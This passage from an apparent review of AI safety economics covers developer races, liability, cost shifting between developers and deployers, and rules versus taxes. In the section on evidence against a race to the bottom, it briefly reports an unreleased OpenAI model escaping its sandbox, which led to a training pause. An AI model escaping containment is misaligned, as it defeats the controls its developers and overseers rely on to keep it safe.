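Developers release new models repeatedly, so each can punish a rival for cutting corners. Suppose our two developers each make one release a year under full liability, and each promises to be careful until the other cheats and never again after that. A developer that cheats earns an extra $40 million that year and loses $110 million every year afterward. Keeping the promise is therefore more profitable for any developer that values a dollar of next year's profit at 27 cents or more today, as almost any company does.

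Without liability, the promise would be useless, because two careful developers would earn $250 million each and two careless ones $300 million each. Full liability makes mutual care more profitable than mutual carelessness, so it can succeed over a long series of releases even though it fails for a single one.

For a promise between two developers to hold, each also has to notice when the other cheats. If cheating takes three releases to discover, each developer has to value next year's profit at least 64% as much as this year's. Audits can help even without fines, by showing each developer what the other is doing. But no promise will hold if one release could decide the whole race, since the loser could never retaliate.

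*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The companies race if that risk is low, but keep pace with safety research if it is high, even without a government requirement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, while hiding new models inside the company makes it harder, because a company that breaks from restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

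In this model, companies fear a disaster because it would destroy them. Without liability, a cyberattack that ruins a hospital would not destroy them. This suggests that liability matters most for accidents that hurt outsiders but leave the industry intact. Courts would also still exist to enforce liability after such accidents.

Whether companies stop racing depends on trust as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't start again once they stop, and each suspects that the other might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, faster news about a rival can tempt each company to keep going until it sees the other stop. This partly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but in this model, news that is fast and reliable enough makes stopping possible.

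### Rivals outside the law

A domestic court may be unable to hold a foreign developer liable. Suppose American law sets damages at $12.5 billion, and the foreign developer takes no precautions and pays no damages. The American developer expects to earn $50 million whether it is careful or not, so slightly higher damages keep it careful. But it would earn $200 million if the law applied to both developers, and its foreign rival earns $450 million.

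The law still prevents harm, since total expected harm is $240 million, compared with $400 million if neither developer is careful. If the chance of an accident grows in proportion to a developer's business, the careless developer becomes more dangerous as it takes customers, but the total is still lower, at $320 million. A rule that binds only one developer is much worse than a common rule, but in this example it is better than no rule.

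Gan also finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a limit on all developers. The developer's rivals may slow down or speed up in response, depending on how large the prize is.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding the commercial advantage of the big American developers. This competition puts those developers at a greater disadvantage if they are careful, but it also gives them a selfish reason to support safety laws that would burden cheaper competitors. Lawmakers should want evidence for such laws from sources other than the companies that would benefit.

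A country can apply its rules to every model sold there, for example by taxing domestic sales. But this works badly for a model that anyone can download, and it doesn't stop a developer from releasing first in a country with weaker rules. Qi expects some developers to do this in response to the EU's AI Act. Governments also face the developers' dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own industry if they think others won't do the same.

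### Evidence that rivals affect precautions

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer dropping a precaution because of its rivals. In February 2026 it dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause development or delay a release if safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as explaining that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other developers carried on.

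Kaplan's reason is overstated for ordinary accidents, where each careful release prevents some harm by itself. It makes more sense for a catastrophe that a rival would soon cause anyway, which is the situation in Tan's model. It is also a convenient reason for a company to give, so it doesn't prove that competition caused the change.

Qi's other example is weaker. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. This shows that OpenAI reacts strongly to rivals, but not that it cut any safety work.

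Developers' public statements fit the two-developer example well. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to make such pacing possible. However, a company gives up very little by supporting a joint slowdown while no agreement exists. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety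 paradox* (Mills, 2026) said that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

There is also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A developer in the two-developer example would never pause alone. The pause also counts somewhat against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race unless they lead to new penalties or a shared prize. But a model that escapes its own developer threatens that developer directly, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would give up as much to protect strangers.

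Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work over time. Most of what we know about competitive pressure comes from a few decisions and the reasons executives gave for them. Qi suggests checking whether companies' release dates cluster. A better test would be whether developers spend less time on safety testing when a rival has just released a model, but outsiders would need the developers' internal testing records to find out.

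## How developers and the companies that build on their models shift safety costs

A developer may also cut its safety work because it expects a business partner to do it instead. Many people use a model through another company's product. For example, a developer might sell access to a software company (the deployer), which builds a diagnostic assistant for doctors (the users).

Developers, the companies that build on their models, and users each lack information that the others have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users know best how they will use the AI but may not know about failures that the developer has already found. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", which means that companies see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with.

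Lawmakers therefore have to choose whom to regulate. If they regulate only developers, a deployer can still use a well-made model recklessly. Rules that apply only to deployers burden many small companies and may miss the company with the most influence over the model. Some risks are also easier for the developer to control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can do more reliably than dozens of deployers with overlapping safeguards.

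The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for model providers, companies that build systems on their models, and deployers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as the system's provider, and makers of defective components can also be held liable under the new Product Liability Directive. American courts could instead treat an AI system like the deployer's employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that the deployer would then owe the system's entire share of the damages.

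### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The backfiring model by Laufer and colleagues has one developer and one deployer. The developer brings the model to safety level *β*₀, and the deployer then raises it to a final level *β*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *β*₁. The developer gets a share *δ* of the revenue and the deployer gets the rest. Their payoffs are

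Developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Deployer: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive that work is for each company. Because the terms are squared, each further step costs more than the one before.

Suppose *r* is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1. The developer's payoff is then *β*₁ − *β*₀², and the deployer's is *β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

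The deployer moves last, so we can work out its choice first. It adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5 above the developer's level, *β*₀. The developer expects this, so its payoff is *β*₀ + 0.5 − *β*₀², which is highest when *β*₀ is 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now suppose the law requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.8, which it already exceeds. If the developer does no safety work, the deployer must now reach 0.8 by itself. The deployer then earns only 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, but that is better than abandoning the product. The developer earns 0.8, up from 0.75, because it saves 0.25 on safety work and loses only 0.2 in revenue. The developer therefore does no safety work, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

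Without the rule, this would not have been worthwhile for the developer. The deployer would have added only 0.5, and the developer would have earned 0.5. The rule in effect guarantees the developer that someone else will deal with the safety problems it leaves.

With the revenue split fixed, a developer that does no safety work earns a payoff equal to the safety level the law requires, as long as that level is between 0.5 and 1.0. This exceeds its original payoff once the required level is above 0.75, so the rule backfires between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75 the rule changes nothing, and above 1.0 it makes the product safer than it was without a rule.

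A developer with a larger share of the revenue has more opportunity to exploit the rule. If the developer gets four-fifths, the rule backfires at levels from about 0.61 to 1.0. If it gets one-fifth, the rule backfires only from 0.9 to 1.0. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the deployer will backfire however the revenue is split, provided both companies get some of it and costs have this squared form.

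In one version of the analysis, the companies can renegotiate the split after the government announces the rule. In an example where *r* is 1, the developer's share rises from 50% to 88%, and safety still falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. In another version, both companies can invest in performance as well as safety. When the rule binds only the deployer, the developer tends to spend on performance and leave safety to the deployer.

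### Why both companies may want a rule

The table compares different rules in the example, with the revenue split still equal.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Deployer must reach 2 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
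| Developer must reach 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Developer must reach 1 and deployer must reach 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A strict rule on the deployer alone doubles safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. Rules on both companies achieve the same level of safety and leave each better off than it would be with no rule.

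A legal minimum for safety can benefit both the developer and the deployer because each does too little safety work without one. An extra unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, but the company that pays for it receives only 1. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by breaking its promise. The legal minimum makes that promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

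But the gain depends on customers paying for safety, so the companies would have no commercial reason to welcome a rule that protects only third parties, such as the hospital in the release example.

### A model in which weak rules do no harm

In Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing deployers, the developer does some safety work before it bargains over fees. The deployers then do further safety work.

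Suppose ten deployers each want their product to reach a safety level of 10, because beyond that point more safety work would cost them more than it saves in accidents. The developer's work takes every product to 4, and each deployer adds the other 6 at a cost of $1 million per unit. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of Tsoy's model.)

If the developer stopped its safety work, each deployer would spend $4 million more to reach the same level of safety. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, each would then pay the developer $2 million less, so the developer would lose $20 million in fees.

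In this example, deployers already reach a safety level of 10, so a rule requiring them to reach 8 changes nothing. A rule requiring 12 makes the products safer, and the developer does at least as much safety work as before. But it reduces profits, and a very strict rule could lead deployers to stop using the model or the developer to leave the market.

The developer may still invest too little in safety. For example, it would skip work that cost $30 million and saved the deployers $40 million if it earned only $20 million from that work. Flat subscription fees lead the developer to invest more in safety than per-token fees do, because they let it capture more of the value.

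A weak rule on the developer can also shift some of the cost to it without making any product safer. If the law made the developer reach 7, each deployer would add 3 instead of 6, and final safety would still be 10. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, a rule that makes the developer do more always raises final safety, because the deployer still adds its usual 0.5.

Fines for accidents and subsidies for deployers' safety work both raise the level of safety that deployers aim for. A subsidy to the developer raises final safety only if the developer's work already makes the products safer than deployers would choose to make them. Otherwise, deployers respond by doing less safety work themselves. Fines reduce the companies' profits, and subsidies cost the government money.

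### Why the two models disagree

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the deployer normally adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever AI model it receives. A legal minimum forces it to make up for the developer's safety cuts, which gives the developer a new reason to cut. In Tsoy's model, deployers instead aim for a fixed final level of safety and make up for any cuts even without a law, so a weak rule gives the developer no new reason to cut.

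A developer's incentive to shift safety work also depends on when the companies bargain over revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to share it before the developer does its safety work, so the developer can leave work to the deployer without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterwards, and a developer that leaves more work to deployers collects lower fees.

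Both kinds of contract probably exist. A deployer with a long fixed-price contract resembles the one in the backfiring model, while a large customer that renegotiates after each release is more like Tsoy's deployers. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common, so the backfiring effect is a reason to draft rules carefully, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

A legislature that doesn't know which model is right could set a minimum for both companies. In the example, this doesn't backfire if the developer's minimum is at least 0.5, the amount it would do anyway. If the minimum were only 0.1, the developer would still cut its work to 0.1 and leave the rest to the deployer.

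Neither model is enough to decide what to do about catastrophes. Tsoy leaves them out and assumes perfect enforcement. Deployers may be unable to make up for a developer's safety cuts when the danger is the AI's own hacking ability, particularly if a criminal can use the AI without going through a deployer.

### When both companies could prevent the accident

So far, only the developer could reduce the risk in the release example. Suppose the developer can train safeguards into the model for $20 million, which halves the chance of an accident, and a deployer can monitor accounts for $30 million, which cuts the chance by 60%. Together these measures cost $50 million and reduce the chance from 2% to 0.4%, the same as thorough precautions.

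The table shows what happens if both companies can pay and have no contract about who takes which precautions.

| Who pays for the $10 billion of harm | Who takes precautions | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer only | 1% | $120 million |
| Deployer | Deployer only | 0.8% | $110 million |
| Developer 60%, deployer 40% | Developer only | 1% | $120 million |
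| Half each | Both, but each only breaks even | 0.4% | $90 million |
| Deployer if it failed to monitor, otherwise developer | Both | 0.4% | $90 million |

If either the developer or the company that builds on its model (the deployer) must pay for all the harm, the other has no financial reason to be careful. Splitting the damages can also discourage precautions, because each company then gains only part of the benefit of its own. For example, suppose monitoring would cost the deployer $30 million and reduce total damages by $60 million. A deployer responsible for 40% of the damages would save only $24 million, so it would lose money by monitoring.

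The last rule works better because it combines negligence for the deployer with strict liability for the developer. The deployer monitors to avoid paying the full cost of an accident. The developer then has to pay for any accident, so it adds safeguards because they save it $40 million. But a court has to be able to tell whether the deployer monitored properly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from accident law and warns that current rules can hold the person who approved the final step liable but not the designer of the faulty component. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) examines similar combinations of strict liability and negligence for health care, where both the AI's producer and its user can take precautions.

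### When a professional can check the AI

A doctor who uses an AI diagnostic assistant can sometimes catch its mistakes, and courts already expect lawyers to catch AI mistakes in their own work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented, treating the errors as professional failures to check the citations.

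*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who must choose between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. An AI recommends one of them. Its recommendation is correct if the AI is reliable, but no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, but checking catches only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but the expert can't see how much the developer has spent.

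If the expert is liable for harm to the patient, she has the right incentive to check the AI's recommendations. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because it would not have to pay for the harm and couldn't charge more for an improvement the expert can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow a bad recommendation without checking it because the developer will pay for the harm.

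In one of their numerical examples, the risky option brings the expert a benefit of 4, but in 30% of cases it causes harm of 20 to the patient and a reputational loss of 4 to the expert. Checking lowers the expert's payoff by 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Under these assumptions, a liable expert ignores the AI if it is right less than about 57% of the time, checks its favorable recommendations if it is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and trusts it above that. An expert who isn't liable never checks.

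In this example, making the expert liable is better until the AI's accuracy without extra investment reaches about 83%. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because improving the AI further is worth more than having the expert check it. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

If the expert cares enough about her reputation, she may check the AI even when the developer is liable, and sometimes more than is worthwhile. She may also refuse to use an AI that she would have used if she were liable herself, because she knows that without that liability she won't bother to check it, and she fears the damage to her reputation.

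De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the expert liable if she doesn't check and the developer liable if she does. This resembles the last rule in the table above but has two weaknesses. The expert may check just to escape liability, even when checking is wasteful. If the AI is so accurate that she doesn't bother to check, the developer never pays and has no reason to improve it. The rule also needs records that prove what she checked and sometimes what she found.

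If the expert could see how accurate the AI was, making her liable would give both her and the developer the right incentives. She would pay more for a better AI, so the developer would profit from improving it. Reliable public tests of accuracy could therefore reduce the need to hold the developer liable for this kind of harm, as long as the expert can afford to pay the damages.

More checking can also substitute for a better model. In a numerical example from *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), one model hallucinates 20% of the time and another 13%, but the better one costs six times as much. Under some market conditions, companies choose the cheaper model and check its output more carefully, and under others they pay for the better one. Neither choice is always right, which is a reason not to require human checking everywhere.

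Deployers may check too little even when they pay for some of the harm, because checking, like safety research, also benefits companies that don't pay for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that this happens whenever liability is incomplete.

Checking will also matter less if AI systems act with less human involvement. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, analyse how to share liability when the manufacturer chooses how many situations its AI can handle without human help. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research finding that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as developers know more about the models than operators do. It concludes that developers should then bear more of the liability. This conclusion is persuasive for an agent that takes thousands of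 actions an hour, since no doctor or lawyer could check them all.

### What contracts do to the legal rule

Companies can use contracts to shift liability costs that the law assigns to them. One way is through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's legal costs or damages. If a court orders a developer to pay $10 million and its customer has indemnified it, the customer ends up paying.

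In principle, contracts can correct a badly chosen rule. Suppose the law makes only the deployer liable in the release example. If the deployer monitors accounts, the developer's safeguards would still save the deployer $40 million in expected damages and cost the developer only $20 million, so the deployer could pay the developer to add them. Tsoy finds something similar in a version of the model where the companies bargain over safety work as well as fees. If a regulator merely splits existing liability between the developer and deployers, the fee changes but safety and profits stay the same.

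This fails if the deployer can't pay for the harm. A deployer with $500 million would save at most $6 million by monitoring, so it would not spend $30 million on it. It would not pay for the developer's safeguards either, and the chance of an accident would stay at 2%. If the law let a large developer escape the victims' claims, it could therefore weaken everyone's incentives by moving liability to small customers.

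Companies that build on a model also need to know whether the developer kept its promises. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that they depend on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves, and that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lack the control to do it well.

Standard terms often favor the AI company. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of several coding tools. Replit's users must cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of the platform. Cursor's users must cover claims over unauthorized use, legal violations or content they submit. JetBrains' users must cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

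Some indemnities protect the customer instead. OpenAI protects business customers against certain claims about its models' output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, which gives them a reason to keep the safeguards on. Microsoft has promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues argue that such a promise can encourage customers to use the product and commit the developer to preventing infringement, because the developer will pay if it fails.

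However, an indemnity can protect a customer less than it appears to. *DevLicOps* (2025) lists conditions a customer may have to meet to keep a vendor's indemnity for AI-written code, including leaving the code unmodified and not combining it with other companies' products. Programmers routinely edit AI-written code to fix bugs, so many customers could lose the protection.

The law also limits what contracts can change. Product liability rules, including the EU's new directive, commonly stop companies from using contract terms to escape liability to people their products injure. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) adds that a contract can divide tasks and costs between companies but can't change the role the AI Act assigns to each.

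## Comparing the instruments and combining them

Contracts can move the cost of an accident from one company to another, but a legislature still has to decide whether a court, a regulator or a tax office should impose that cost. The right choice depends on the harm, and the instruments often work better together.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run.

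Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, which favors liability, because a developer that had to pay for the harm would adjust its precautions to each release. A regulator that can't tell releases apart has to set one rule for all of them. If it requires the thorough precautions of the release example, the rule is too strict for a release that could cause only $1 billion of harm instead of $10 billion. Obeying it costs society $54 million in precautions and expected harm, while taking no precautions would cost only $20 million. For a release that could cause $100 billion of harm, the same rule is too weak. The fourth level of precaution, which costs $80 million and cuts the risk to 0.2%, would prevent another $200 million of expected harm for another $30 million.

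Liability also makes use of what victims know, as Shavell points out. A hospital notices immediately when its scanners go down, so no official has to look for the accident. But the hospital may not know which model the attacker used, and finding out could require an investigation that only a state can carry out.

The ability to pay favors acting before harm, because far more companies can pay a $40 million tax than $10 billion in damages.

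The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to act early. In theory, courts can make up for it by raising damages. If victims win in only a quarter of cases, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive to be careful. But in the release example, that would mean damages of $40 billion, which even fewer developers could pay.

Liability costs less to enforce than regulation, and the difference can be large. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant pays this for each one, but a court has to check only after a fire. Since the threat of a lawsuit has already persuaded restaurants to install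 sprinklers, only one in a hundred has a fire, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections cost less than universal ones, but they have to continue however safe restaurants become.

This is a weak argument against auditing frontier developers, because there are few of them. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. At $500,000 per person-year, an audit a hundred times as large would cost roughly $25 million, which is less than the $110 million society saves in the release example when a developer moves from no precautions to thorough ones. The argument is much stronger against auditing the companies that build products on these models. Inspecting 10,000 of them at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion, and most would never have caused a serious accident.

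Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment directly. AI poses both kinds of risk. An agent that causes a stranger to lose their place in a fitness class has caused an ordinary accident, while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the hazards regulated directly, such as toxic waste dumps.

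| | Liability | Audits | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | After harm | Before harm | Before harm |
| **Information the state needs** | Who caused the harm and what it cost; under negligence, also what care was reasonable | Which precautions are right and whether the company took them | The expected harm at each level of precaution |
| **What the company must be able to pay** | The whole harm | A fine large enough to make cheating unprofitable | The expected harm |
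| **Effect on precaution** | Strong if victims get paid | Raises it to the required standard but no further | Strong only if precautions lower the tax |
| **Effect on activity level** | Strict liability discourages releases that cost more than they are worth; negligence often doesn't | Small, unless a regulator can block releases | Discourages releases, though a flat tax can stop good ones |
| **Enforcer** | Victims and courts | Auditors and a regulator | Tax officials, probably with help from auditors |
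| **Main failure** | Victims can't prove their case, or the company can't pay | The auditor misses the problem or applies a poor standard | Officials can't measure the risk |

### Weitzman on prices and quantities

Taxes and damages put a price on risk and let the company decide how much precaution to take, while a rule fixes the amount. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that the two approaches work equally well if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. Their results differ when the regulator is unsure what precautions cost.

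Suppose the regulator wants developers to do the right number of months of safety testing. The advantage of a price over a fixed number of months is approximately

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here *σ*² measures how wrong the regulator may be about the cost of another month. *C*″ is how fast that cost rises as testing continues. *B*″ is a negative number that measures how fast the benefit of another month falls. The price is better if Δ is positive, which happens when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls.

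For example, suppose the regulator expects six months of testing to be best, because another month would then cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. The cost of another month rises by $2 million with each month of testing, and the regulator's estimate of that cost is equally likely to be $4 million too high or too low. If the regulator takes $10 million off the developer's tax for every month of testing, the developer tests for four months if costs are higher than estimated and eight if they are lower, whereas a rule requiring six months of testing produces six months in both cases.

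If the benefit of another month of testing falls by only $0.5 million each month, the price is better than the rule by $3 million. The developer tests less when testing is expensive, and this reduces safety only slightly. If the benefit falls by $8 million each month, the rule is better by $12 million, because stopping two months early is then very dangerous.

A rule is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply past a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Protecting an AI model from theft could have a similar threshold, since security that is slightly too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service may be nearly worthless against it. A tax whose rate jumped at the threshold could also work, but the regulator would need to know where the threshold was, which it would also need to know to write a good rule.

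Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not appear in the formula because it hurts rules and taxes equally, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer rules. But the most dangerous models may also be the most expensive to make safe. A developer facing a fixed tax rate would then do less testing on the models that need it most, which would favor a rule.

Weitzman also finds that prices do better when many companies with unrelated costs contribute to the same goal, because those that can take precautions cheaply will take more of them. This is a better argument for taxing thousands of deployers than for taxing a few frontier developers with similar technology. A rule can also be easier to enforce than a tax. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, it is easier to check whether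 a developer monitors accounts for misuse than to measure the risk that remains.

Weitzman (2019) concludes in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that countries can apply the same formula even when they respond to each other's policies. This result assumes that the countries' uncertainties are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI because developers everywhere use similar methods.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

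Guerreiro and colleagues study a different problem, in which the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't see how optimistic it is. The developer can sell its product to everyone immediately or start with a limited trial. A trial may reveal how harmful the product is, and the developer can then withdraw it.

Making the developer pay for actual harm fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. A tax based on the regulator's estimate of the harm corrects much of this, but the developer still chooses the size of the trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to lead to a profitable launch, so it runs a larger trial than the regulator would want. To correct this, the regulator would have to base each developer's tax rate on that developer's beliefs, and developers could then lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

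The best policy in the model has two stages. If the risk is high, the regulator first limits the number of people in the trial. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always want at least as many users as the limit allows. The policy also works if the developer couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a voluntary example of a limited trial, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

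This is a good argument for releasing risky models in stages, but only if the trial is informative. In the release example, if the risk is proportional to the number of users, a trial of a careless release with a twentieth of the users would have a 0.1% chance of an accident, so 999 in 1,000 such trials would look safe. The evidence would have to come from testing the model's hacking skills and attacking its safeguards during the trial.

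The model also evaluates every policy using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is too pessimistic will block useful products. If the developer can't withdraw the product, as with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, there is no second stage, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the release at the start. Guerreiro and colleagues think damages work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the danger, and courts can make developers pay.

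### Should rules or liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation to be the main instrument, with liability filling the gaps until good rules exist and supporting those rules afterwards. Weil replied that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance.

One of the best arguments for putting regulation first is that liability lets the most optimistic company decide whether a risky release goes ahead. Suppose five fully liable developers could each make the minor release, which would earn $70 million and isn't worth its risks. Four estimate the risk correctly and decide against it, but the fifth thinks the risk is only 40% of its true level. It expects standard precautions and damages to cost $60 million, so it goes ahead, at a true cost to society of $120 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder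 is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A rule requiring certain precautions would apply to all five developers, however low their estimates of the risk.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which gives a more cautious company, the insurer, a say before the release. This helps, but a developer can shop around for the most optimistic insurer, so the winner's curse may return.

Weil also has a good argument against relying on rules. If a precaution is so clearly worthwhile that a regulator can safely require it, a liable developer will probably take it anyway. The harder problem is finding precautions nobody has thought of yet, and strict liability rewards developers for finding them. Weil blames strict regulation since 1974 for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the United States.

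The reply to Weil is that a liable developer takes obvious precautions only if it expects to pay for the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give many reasons why it might not expect to. Judges sometimes limit liability because they consider an enormous award unfair, even when the company could pay it. Weil's point about unknown precautions is also stronger against a detailed list of required safeguards than against staged approval, where the developer must provide evidence that its model is safe enough to release more widely.

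Weil accepts several limits to his approach. Developers may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign state, however much they would owe in damages, so he thinks some regulation and direct government help with security may be necessary. Liability would also work poorly if governments took over the most powerful AI projects. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help with harm across borders, but he doubts that it is feasible.

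The two sides' plans are similar in that somebody outside the company could stop a dangerous release under either one. Weil calls his insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid". When the possible loss is small enough to insure, an insurer with money at stake may be better than an official at stopping such a release. But Trout expected nobody to sell more than $500 million of catastrophe cover, so for the $10 billion accident in the release example, Weil's plan would mostly depend on how much capital developers could raise.

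### Rules and liability as complements

Governments often use both safety rules and liability, as they do with new medicines and toxic waste. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. Economists used to treat the two as substitutes and recommend whichever was cheaper to run. For instance, the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make most people careful when they cut down a tree near a neighbor's house, so a permit system isn't worth setting up.

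For example, if strict liability also applies to the releases that could cause $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion of harm, the regulator can set the minimum at standard precautions. This wastes $10 million on the smallest release, whereas requiring thorough precautions would waste $34 million. Liability then pushes the developer of the $10 billion release to take thorough precautions if it has more than $5 billion to lose, and the developer of the $100 billion release to take the fourth level of precautions if it has more than $15 billion to lose. A developer with too little to lose must still meet the minimum.

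Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason to use both, which applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under a negligence rule, a company may not know how much care a court will require. It therefore chooses its level of precaution *x* to minimize

*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)*A*(*x*)

where *C* is the cost of precaution, *A* is the expected harm and *R* is the chance that a court would find that level of care too low. Extra care helps the company in two ways, by making an accident less likely and by making it less likely to get the blame. If the company is fairly sure what courts require, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being blamed, so it may take too much. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes that chance, and it takes too little. AI developers are probably in the second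 position, since courts have decided so few cases about them.

A minimum safety rule can correct this. Kolstad and colleagues find that the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability. Suppose the developer in the release example thinks a court is 50% likely to require no precautions, 25% likely to require standard ones and 25% likely to require thorough ones. Its expected costs are $100 million with no precautions, $45 million with standard ones and $50 million with thorough ones, so it chooses standard precautions.

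Suppose a new law requires at least standard precautions. If the developer then thinks that courts are equally likely to require standard or thorough precautions, standard ones cost it $70 million and thorough ones still cost $50 million. It therefore chooses thorough precautions, although the law requires only standard ones. But if the courts that would have accepted no precautions now accept the legal minimum, the developer still chooses standard precautions. In a comment on the theory, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) show that it also needs a mild extra assumption.

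Kolstad and colleagues make an exception for cases where a court will never hold the company liable. The rule then has to require the best level of precaution, because liability won't lead the company to take more precaution than the rule requires.

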